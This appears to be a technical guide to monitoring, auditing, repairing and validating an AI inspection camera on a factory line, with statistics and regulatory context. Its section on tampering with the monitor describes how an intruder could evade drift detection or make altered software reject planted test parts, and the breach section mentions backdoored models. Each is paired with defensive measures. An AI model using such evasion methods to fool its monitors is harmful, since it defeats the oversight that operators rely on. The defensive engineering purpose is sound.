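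Statistical methods can correct for selective labels under certain conditions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates a model's performance when the inputs have shifted and past decisions have determined which cases have labels. On intensive-care records, its method was more accurate than methods that handle only one of these problems. Such corrections generally need every kind of case to have some chance of getting a label, which is another reason to check passed parts at random.

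### What an audit of 200 parts can find

The random hand checks that limit the damage from an attack can also reveal an ordinary decline. The parts that staff check in this way are called an audit sample. Suppose the camera's miss rate has risen to 10%. Ten defective parts a day are now hidden among 9,415 passed ones. If staff check 200 of these, the expected number of misses they find each day is

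$$200 \times \frac{10}{9{,}415} \approx 0.21$$

or one about every five days. The probability that $d$ days of audits find none is about $(1 - 200/9{,}415)^{10d}$, which first drops below 5% at $d = 14$. By then 140 defective parts have reached customers, at a cost of $70,000.

Finding one defective part is also weak evidence that anything has changed. Even with a miss rate of 1%, the factory would find at least one in a 14-day audit 26% of the time. If it waits until it finds two within 14 days, the risk of a false alarm falls to about 3.5%, but the chance of noticing a 10% miss rate drops to 80%.

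Larger audits are expensive. If a careful check costs $2, the same as a second look at a false reject, 200 checks cost $400 a day. At a 1% miss rate, the camera saves only $510 a day compared with manual inspection, so the audit would use up most of that saving.

Staff can find more misses by checking the most doubtful parts. Koebler and colleagues do something similar, requesting labels only when their estimate becomes too uncertain and choosing the cases that contribute most to the uncertainty. Suppose 900 of the passed parts scored just short of rejection, and these include eight of the ten misses. If staff check 150 of those 900 and 50 of the other 8,515, they find about 1.3 misses a day, six times as many as before. Because they checked one in six of the doubtful parts and one in 170 of the rest, they estimate the total by counting each miss found in the doubtful group as six and each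 miss found in the rest as 170.

The gain depends on the camera's confidence being lower when it makes a mistake. If a new kind of crack gets an ordinary score, all ten misses will be in the larger group, and the same 200 checks will find one only about every 17 days. Staff should therefore always check some of the confident passes.

The factory could also train a model on the audit results. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use a small set of newly labelled cases to train an "audit model", which predicts where an older model is likely to be wrong. The method needs no assumption about the kind of shift, because the new labels reflect whatever has changed. But this factory would have far too few misses to learn from. Even at a 10% miss rate, a month of random audits would find only four or five.

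### Planting known defects

Staff can get faster results by planting known defective parts on the line, as in the user trial. With 20 planted parts a day, a camera with a 10% miss rate misses about two a day, while one with a 1% miss rate misses about one every five days, so a few days are enough to tell them apart.

Planted parts measure performance only on defects that someone already knows about. If a worn tool starts making a new kind of crack, the camera may miss every one and still catch the planted parts as reliably as before. The set of planted parts can also become outdated. After a customer tightens the tolerance, the planted parts are still defective, but they include none of the short scratches that now count as defects. Only the random audit can find those scratches, and only if the auditors apply the new standard.

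The choice of parts also affects the measured miss rate. If staff reuse the same 20 defective parts every day and the camera always misses the same one, the measured rate will stay at 5%, even if the camera misses only 1% of all defective parts. A pool of several hundred parts, from many batches and with both old and recent flaws, reduces this problem. Staff should add parts with any new kind of defect that an audit or a customer finds.

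### Tracking the error rate over time

The sequential test in the live trial ended with a verdict, but monitoring has no planned end. The factory can adapt the test by keeping its likelihood ratio as a running score, which starts at 1 and now compares a miss rate of 10% with one of 2%. Each planted part that is missed multiplies the score by $0.10/0.02 = 5$, and each one that is caught multiplies it by $0.90/0.98 \approx 0.918$.

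If the true miss rate is 2% or less, and the results are independent, the score does not grow on average. The chance that it reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, no matter how long monitoring continues. If the miss rate is 10%, the score usually reaches 20 after about 40 planted parts, or two days.

The score barely grows if the true miss rate is 5%. To detect smaller increases, the factory can compute a second score that uses 5% instead of 10% and monitor the average of the two. The average has the same guarantee, although a 5% miss rate would still take a couple of weeks to detect.

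A long healthy period can delay the detection of a later failure. After 30 days at a miss rate of 1%, the first score is so close to zero that a later failure would take more than three extra weeks to bring it back to 1. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below that. Each reset creates another opportunity for a false alarm, so the alarm limit has to be higher. With an alarm limit of 5,000, a camera that misses no more than 2% of planted parts will produce on average at most one false alarm per 5,000 planted parts, or 250 working days. A rise in the miss rate to 10% then takes about five days to detect instead of two.

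Automatic labels can supplement a small number of true answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method in which a second model labels every case in each round of monitoring and people label a few. The method uses the average difference between the two sets of labels to correct the second model's bias.

Suppose the camera flags 594 parts in a day, and a slower model classifies 450 of them (75.8%) as good. Inspectors examine a random 60 and find that 50 are good, whereas the slower model had classified 45 of them as good. Adding the difference, $5/60 = 8.3$ percentage points, gives an estimate of 84.1%, or about 500 false rejects. The slower model can be wrong without biasing the result, as long as the inspectors are right and choose their 60 parts at random. A good second model makes the estimate more precise,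 because the differences between its labels and the inspectors' labels then vary little. The method helps less with misses, because 200 audited parts will usually contain no missed defect from which to estimate a correction. Across several case studies, the method tracked errors more accurately and quickly than methods that used only human labels or no human labels.

### Tampering with the monitor

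All of these methods depend on genuine monitoring data, which an intruder may falsify. Zhou and colleagues note that fraudsters constantly change tactics to avoid detection. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, lists validating and securing the monitors as one of its ten practices.

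A drift detector's reference sample is a weak point. Some factories may compare each week's photographs with the previous week's, so that seasonal changes don't set off alarms. Someone who dims the picture by 1% a week could then stay below the alarm threshold every time, and after 26 weeks the photographs would be 23% darker. An ageing lamp could have the same effect. Also comparing the photographs with a fixed sample, stored where the camera's software can't alter it, would reveal both problems.

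The factory can stop an attacker from predicting which parts staff will audit by choosing them at random on a separate computer after the camera has recorded its verdicts, and by holding the day's output until the audit is finished. Planted parts must also look like any others to the camera. If their serial numbers all fall in the same range, altered software could read the numbers, reject those parts and pass real defects. Anyone who can edit the audit results can hide a failure without touching the camera, so a second person should recheck a few parts and compare the findings with the stored record.

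The factory can test the monitor the same way it tests the camera. Besides hiding disguised defective parts in the audit sample, as suggested earlier, a supervisor could enter a run of fake misses in the planted-parts log once a month. The supervisor would time how long the alarm takes to reach someone with the authority to act, then delete the fake entries.

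## Deciding when to stop, repair and validate again

Whoever receives an alarm can keep using the camera, recalibrate it, retrain its model, switch to another inspection method, or stop the line. A supervisor with a late order will probably want to keep using the camera, so the factory should decide beforehand which action follows each kind of alarm and who may overrule that decision.

The costs from earlier sections suggest where to set the limits. At a miss rate of 1% and a false reject rate of 5%, the camera saves $510 a day compared with manual inspection. If the miss rate rises to 10%, the camera costs $3,990 a day more than manual inspection. Let $p$ be the probability that this has happened. Manual inspection is the better choice when

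$$3{,}990\,p > 510\,(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{510}{4{,}500} \approx 11\%$$

Suppose such failures occur in 2% of fortnights. The random audit described earlier raises an alarm after two misses in 14 days. It detects about 80% of these failures and gives a false alarm in 3.5% of healthy fortnights, so the probability of a real failure after an alarm is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.035} \approx 32\%$$

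The probability of a failure after a failed audit is well above the 11% threshold for switching to manual inspection, so the factory should switch at once. A drift detector might go off in 60% of fortnights with a failure but also in 30% of healthy ones. The probability of a failure after its alarm is only about 4%, so the camera should keep running while engineers test it. These calculations assume that failures occur in 2% of fortnights. That figure is a guess, but switching after a failed audit is right if the true rate is above about 0.6%.

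| Trigger | First action | Before normal use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm on two days in a row | Continue, and run known defective parts until the sequential test of 2% against 5% ends | The test favours 2%. If it favours 5%, fall back, then recalibrate or retrain |
| Failed audit or planted-part alarm | Fall back to manual inspection | Engineers find the cause, and the repaired camera passes the full acceptance test |
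| New product or new tolerance | Inspect the affected parts by hand | The camera passes the acceptance test with the new parts or labels |
| Model update | Keep the old model in control and run the new one in shadow mode | The new model meets both error limits and passes a paired test |
| Suspected breach | Stop until an inspection method that the intruder can't reach is ready | Staff restore a trusted version, and it passes a test on parts kept apart |

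After a failed audit, the factory must also decide what to do with parts that the camera has already passed. In fourteen days at a 10% miss rate, the camera passes about 140 defective parts among roughly 132,000. Rechecking them all at $2 each would cost $264,000, while the returns would cost $70,000. The factory would therefore do better to accept the returns for ordinary defects, but it should recheck or recall the parts if a crack could injure someone.

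### A fallback that works when someone needs it

In a runtime fallback, software monitors the camera during use and switches to a simpler method when a preset condition occurs, such as a late result, a photograph darker than any in the test, or a supervisor pressing a button. The simpler method could be manual inspection or an automatic gauge that measures each part's width.

A gauge is useful because engineers can easily verify it with blocks of known width. But it can't detect a hairline crack, so it can replace the camera only for defects that change a part's dimensions. The factory has to check for other defects by hand or stop making parts that might have them.

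The switch can fail too. Let $s$ be the share of defective parts in a bad condition for which the switch hands over in time, $b$ the fallback's miss rate, and $m_{\text{bad}}$ the camera's miss rate in that condition. The combined miss rate is

$$m = s\,b + (1-s)\,m_{\text{bad}}$$

Suppose the lens fogs up and the camera starts to miss 40% of defective parts. If the switch to manual inspection works for 90% of all defective parts and inspectors miss 5% of those they check, the combined miss rate is $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 8.5\%$. A perfect switch would reduce it only to 5%, still above the 2% limit. The factory would have to improve the manual inspection as well, perhaps by having two people check each part.

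Engineers can test the switch by unplugging the camera, covering the lens or delaying its results. Fifty-nine successful handovers in a row would show with 95% confidence that the switch works at least 95% of the time under the conditions they tried. They should also time the handovers. A line that makes 10,000 parts in a 16-hour day produces about ten a minute, so a five-minute handover lets about 50 parts through uninspected.

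Manual inspection needs a drill under realistic conditions. If the available inspectors can check 250 parts an hour and the line makes 625, someone has to slow the line to 40% of its normal speed. The drill may show that nobody on the night shift is allowed to do that, or that the inspectors are out of practice. It can also reveal shared weaknesses, such as a gauge that runs on the camera's computer and fails when that computer crashes.

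Returning control to the camera should be harder than taking it away. If the switch gives control back as soon as the picture brightens, a flickering lamp could make control alternate all day. The camera should have to catch a set number of known defective parts before it regains control.

### Choosing a repair

Staff can fix some faults without a new model by cleaning a lens, replacing a lamp or tightening a loose camera mount. They can then rerun the known parts to check that performance has recovered. If a permanent change in the parts or the lighting caused the fault, the engineers have to adapt the software.

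**Recalibration** is the quickest way to do this. The earlier correction by Han and colleagues, called SPARC, uses eight photographs of good parts to replace the detector's description $f$ of each patch with

$$f' = f - VV^{\top}(f - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average description of the same position across the eight photographs, and the columns of $V$ are the directions in which the eight differ from that average. There can be at most seven such directions, and the rest of the description stays the same. A change that affects all eight photographs equally becomes part of $\mu$, so the correction does not remove it. The correction should therefore work better for lighting that varies from part to part than for a lamp that has dimmed evenly.

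Most of the improvement came from the form of the correction. Across three detectors, SPARC raised AUROC by an average of 12.9 points on the datasets with deliberate shifts, while three other corrections that used the same eight photographs changed it by between −0.5 and +1.8 points. The average gain remained positive even when three of the eight "good" parts were defective, but fewer defective parts were enough to make the detectors worse at outlining flaws.

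Recalibrating when nothing has changed can make a detector worse. On the datasets without a deliberate shift, two of seven detectors lost between one and two points of AUROC. SPARC also changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer has a known miss rate, and engineers have to reset and retest it.

**Continual learning** updates a model repeatedly as conditions change. Its usual problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network gets worse at old cases as it learns new ones. A common remedy, replay, mixes some old examples into each round of training. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, a benchmark from May 2026, tested several methods on magnetic-tile photographs that became more distorted over ten stages.

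| Method | Colour drift | Blur | Geometric drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods designed for continual learning | 52–57% | 52–58% | 48–53% |
| PatchCore with replay | 83.6% | 83.2% | 50.9% |
| DINOSaur | 92.8% | 89.1% | 51.9% |

The figures are AUROC, averaged over all ten stages after the last update. The specialised methods did little better than chance, while the older PatchCore did well on colour and blur. Replay alone doesn't explain its success, because another older detector, EfficientAD, scored only about 57% with replay. DINOSaur, the method proposed with the benchmark, never retrains its neural network. It stores descriptions of good parts from each stage separately, so learning a new stage can't overwrite an old one. Adding a stage took less than 30 seconds on a small factory computer.

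Rotating, shifting and warping the pictures reduced every method to about chance level. A factory whose camera has moved should therefore fix the mount before retraining the model. The drift was artificial, so real camera movement might be less damaging. But the results for colour drift were also far from meeting the factory's limits. At a fixed threshold, DINOSaur missed 14% of defective tiles and PatchCore missed 47%.

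Continual learning may also teach a system to accept defects that develop gradually, a risk the benchmark did not test. For example, if a wearing tool scratches parts slightly deeper each week, the system may learn to treat the scratch as normal. People have to verify the photographs used for each update, and the updated model has to catch a fixed set of old defects.

Leaving the model alone is sometimes the best choice. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when adjustments help and when they do harm. One adjustment adapted an image classifier to the average properties of each incoming batch and combined its answers for every picture and its mirror image. This worked well when different kinds of object arrived together, but when the pictures arrived grouped by kind, the adjusted classifier's accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unadjusted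 model. A factory that makes one product at a time could have the same problem.

PORTAL decides which version of the model to use for each batch, using a small number of correct labels. Each label tests every version on the same picture, so pictures on which all versions agree can't affect the choice. PORTAL stops requesting labels when those left in its budget couldn't change the decision. In the grouped test, it reached 51.3%, so its main benefit was avoiding the harmful adjustment.

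A small budget can easily lead to the wrong choice. In one comparison of two versions, 75 true answers left a 24–39% chance of picking the worse one. The mathematics shows why. If the better version's accuracy is higher by $\Delta$, the sampling bias is $b$, and the difference between the two versions' results on one case has standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of choosing wrongly after $m$ answers is approximately

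$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\Delta + b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose a new model is right and the old one wrong on 6% of parts, and the reverse is true on 4%. Then $\Delta$ is 2 points and $\sigma$ is about 0.32. Without bias, the chance of choosing the old model by mistake is 29% after 75 answers and 8% after 500. Now suppose most answers come from parts that the old model flagged, and this biases the comparison by 3 points in the old model's favour. The chance of a wrong choice becomes 61% after 75 answers and 76% after 500, because more answers reduce the random error but not the bias.

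Old labels can mislead in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues suddenly reversed which labels were correct in a simulated stream, a version of the method that relied on its past data requested no new labels, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Giving older labels less weight brought accuracy back up to 67.7%. These experiments used public image collections and simulations, not factory data, but the lesson about keeping a few labels for regular checks applies to any budget.

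### Automatic retraining in automotive plants

Some factories have too many models for people to manage each update. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has managed models in several automotive plants since 2023. It now covers more than 200 pairs of models on ten production lines. One model in each pair predicts how the process will respond to its settings. The other learns how to adjust those settings by using the first as a simulation.

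Software checks each plant's models every week. It starts retraining if performance has fallen past the plant's limit, if someone has changed the equipment, or if enough new data has arrived. It then tests several candidate predictors on past production runs not used in training. The system trains and compares several control policies only after a predictor passes, since a policy trained in a bad simulation would learn the wrong behavior.

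Part of the test is the process capability index. For a process with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and with specification limits $L$ and $U$, it is

$$C_{pk} = \min\left(\frac{U-\mu}{3\sigma},\ \frac{\mu-L}{3\sigma}\right)$$

If a part must be between 9.9 and 10.1 mm wide, and the process averages 10.02 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, the index is $0.08/0.06 \approx 1.33$. A higher value means more room before the nearest limit. A control policy's score combines this index with the policy's training reward and subtracts a penalty for departing from the operators' usual settings. A new model must beat the current one and also meet fixed minimum standards, so that a poor model can't replace one that has become even worse.

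A PID controller runs alongside the learned policy at all times. PID controllers are standard devices that correct a process based on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. The controller takes over when the learned policy is unavailable or recommends a setting outside the allowed range, or when an operator switches the policy off. It has done so between model versions and during an early installation, without interrupting production.

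About 22% of retrained models failed their tests, which is a good reason to have a gate. The evidence for the system's benefits is weaker. The average index was 2.63 without control, 3.05 with the PID controller and 3.37 to 3.81 with the learned policies. The advertised improvement of 28–45% is relative to no control, a baseline that the company simulated with its own predictor. Against the PID controller, the gain was 10–25%. Even at the lowest average, the nearest limit is almost eight standard deviations from the mean, so the higher index may have prevented few bad parts.

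The people who built the system also evaluated it, using their employer's internal data. Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents, but without the number of operating hours, nobody can calculate an upper bound on the risk. They also report that operators at one plant overrode 23% of 15 policies when the system didn't penalise unfamiliar settings, but no whole number out of 15 gives 23%. The penalty also has a drawback, because the usual settings may be wrong after a change of material.

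### Thirty cases fixed and ten broken

When a new version of the model is ready, engineers should run it and the old one on the same parts. Suppose they test both on 500 defective and 1,500 good parts. The old model gets 80 wrong and the new one gets 60 wrong, because it corrects 30 of the old model's mistakes but makes 10 new ones.

Only these 40 parts can show which model is better, since both models did equally well on the rest. If neither were better, each of the 40 would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The two-sided probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 is

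$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{40}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{40} \approx 0.002$$

This is the exact McNemar test. Comparing 80 errors in 2,000 with 60 in 2,000 as if they came from separate samples would give a $p$ of about 0.09. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation between easy and difficult parts. Like the earlier tests, the McNemar test assumes independent results.

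A $p$ of 0.002 is strong evidence that the new model makes fewer mistakes, but engineers still have to examine the ten mistakes it introduced. Suppose those ten are all missed defects, and the 30 mistakes it fixed were all false rejects. The old model missed 5 of the 500 defective parts and the new one misses 15, so the miss rate has risen from 1% to 3%, which is over the limit. On the line, two extra misses a day would cost $1,000 and 198 fewer false rejects would save only $396, so the factory should reject the new model even though it is significantly more accurate overall.

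The ten parts may also have something in common, such as a supplier or a type of crack. If so, the engineers should test more parts of that kind before deciding. A rule agreed beforehand could block any update that misses a dangerous crack the old model caught, whatever the overall result.

A factory that tests many updates may pass a useless one by luck. And if each version is allowed to be 0.3 points worse than the last, ten updates could add 3 points to the miss rate. Engineers should therefore compare each candidate with both the current model and the originally approved one, and regularly replace some of the test parts.

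### After a breach

A breach calls for a different procedure because the intruder may have altered the evidence as well as the camera. Suppose that on 20 June the factory discovers someone using a stolen password. The first suspicious login in the logs was on 3 May, but the intruder might have got in earlier. The model file last matched its fingerprint in an offline check on 15 April. The model could have been compromised at any time after that check, so every test result, label and log from the camera's systems since then is suspect.

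The date may differ between components. If nobody has verified the training labels since January, the factory can trust only a copy of the labels from January or before. Staff can then proceed as follows:

1. Disconnect the affected computers, and save copies of their disks and logs for investigators. Restarting or retraining could destroy evidence.
2. Inspect parts using people, equipment and accounts that the intruder couldn't reach.
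3. Close the way in and replace passwords. Otherwise the intruder can alter the restored system too.
4. Restore the model, threshold, image-processing software and training data from copies that predate the earliest possible compromise of each.
5. Test the restored camera on parts that staff kept locked away, with the true answers stored offline.
6. Return to use in stages, beginning with shadow mode.

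Staff shouldn't keep a suspect model just because it passes tests, since it might still contain a backdoor. If no clean copy exists, engineers have to train a new model on a clean computer using data they can trust.

The test set should include physical parts as well as stored photographs, because photographs test only the model, while physical parts also test the lens, the lamps, the threshold and the arm that removes rejected parts. Passing this test shows that the restored camera still works as it did before. That may no longer be good enough, since a set sealed in January may contain none of the products introduced in spring, and a model from April may handle June's material badly. The factory therefore also needs to test the camera on some new parts that inspectors have checked with trusted equipment.

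Staff also need to check the parts that the camera passed during the suspect period, which would number about 376,000 over forty working days. If they check a random 3,000 and find nothing wrong, up to about 376 of the parts could still be defective by the rule of three. If the intruder might have been helping a particular supplier, staff should check that supplier's parts separately, because a general sample could easily miss a few hundred bad parts from one source.

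### What the law requires after a change

The legal duties depend on what the camera is for. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include the safety components of some regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act and clarified what counts as a safety function, excluding quality control unrelated to safety. A camera used only to detect scratches is therefore probably not high-risk, while one that stops a robot when a person comes close probably performs a safety function.

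Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It lists backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform after they go on the market. The amendment replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the European Commission must include in guidance published by 2 September 2027.

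A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in that assessment are not substantial modifications.

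The amendment postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from most of the requirements until their design changes significantly. A factory should ask its supplier whether a planned update would count as a significant change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the supporting technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

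Articles 15 and 72 of the AI Act no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should then not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

Those machinery rules will change on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Under the new regulation, a substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protective measures. Taylor Wessing's *New rules for machinery products* (2023) notes that whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A factory could take on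 those obligations by retraining the software that keeps a robot away from people. Safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning also need a third-party assessment, according to a European Parliament summary.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies for authorisation of the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

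The format of the FDA's procedure would suit an ordinary factory camera, although the procedure itself doesn't cover one. A plan for the camera could allow monthly retraining on photographs of existing products if the new model misses no more than 11 of 910 defective parts and passes the paired test. The plan would exclude new products and new types of model, which would need a full validation.

### Connecting claims to evidence

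After several updates, people may no longer know which test results still support which claims. An assurance case is a structured document that records these connections. It begins with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each, and explains why that evidence is sufficient.

For the inspection camera, the main claim might be that it can control station 4 until 31 March. One supporting claim is that it misses at most 2% of defective parts, and the evidence is the acceptance test. Another is that staff will notice within about a week if the miss rate rises to 10%, and the evidence is the planted parts and the monthly alarm drill. A third is that manual inspection can take over within two minutes, and the evidence is the handover tests. The document also lists assumptions, such as that the lamps stay the same and the test parts resemble those on the line.

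If the factory then replaces its lamps, engineers can find every claim that depends on the old ones. They have to repeat the acceptance test and check the brightness limit that triggers the fallback. They can keep the results on how fast inspectors work if the new lamps don't affect manual inspection. After a breach, they can look up everything that relied on the compromised computer.

A well-organised document can still contain a bad argument, particularly if its writers looked only for evidence in their favour. Someone who did not build the camera should look for ways each claim could be false even though its evidence is genuine. For example, the acceptance test might be correct, but all of its cracked parts might have come from one broken tool. The team would then have to test the camera on other cracks or narrow the claim.
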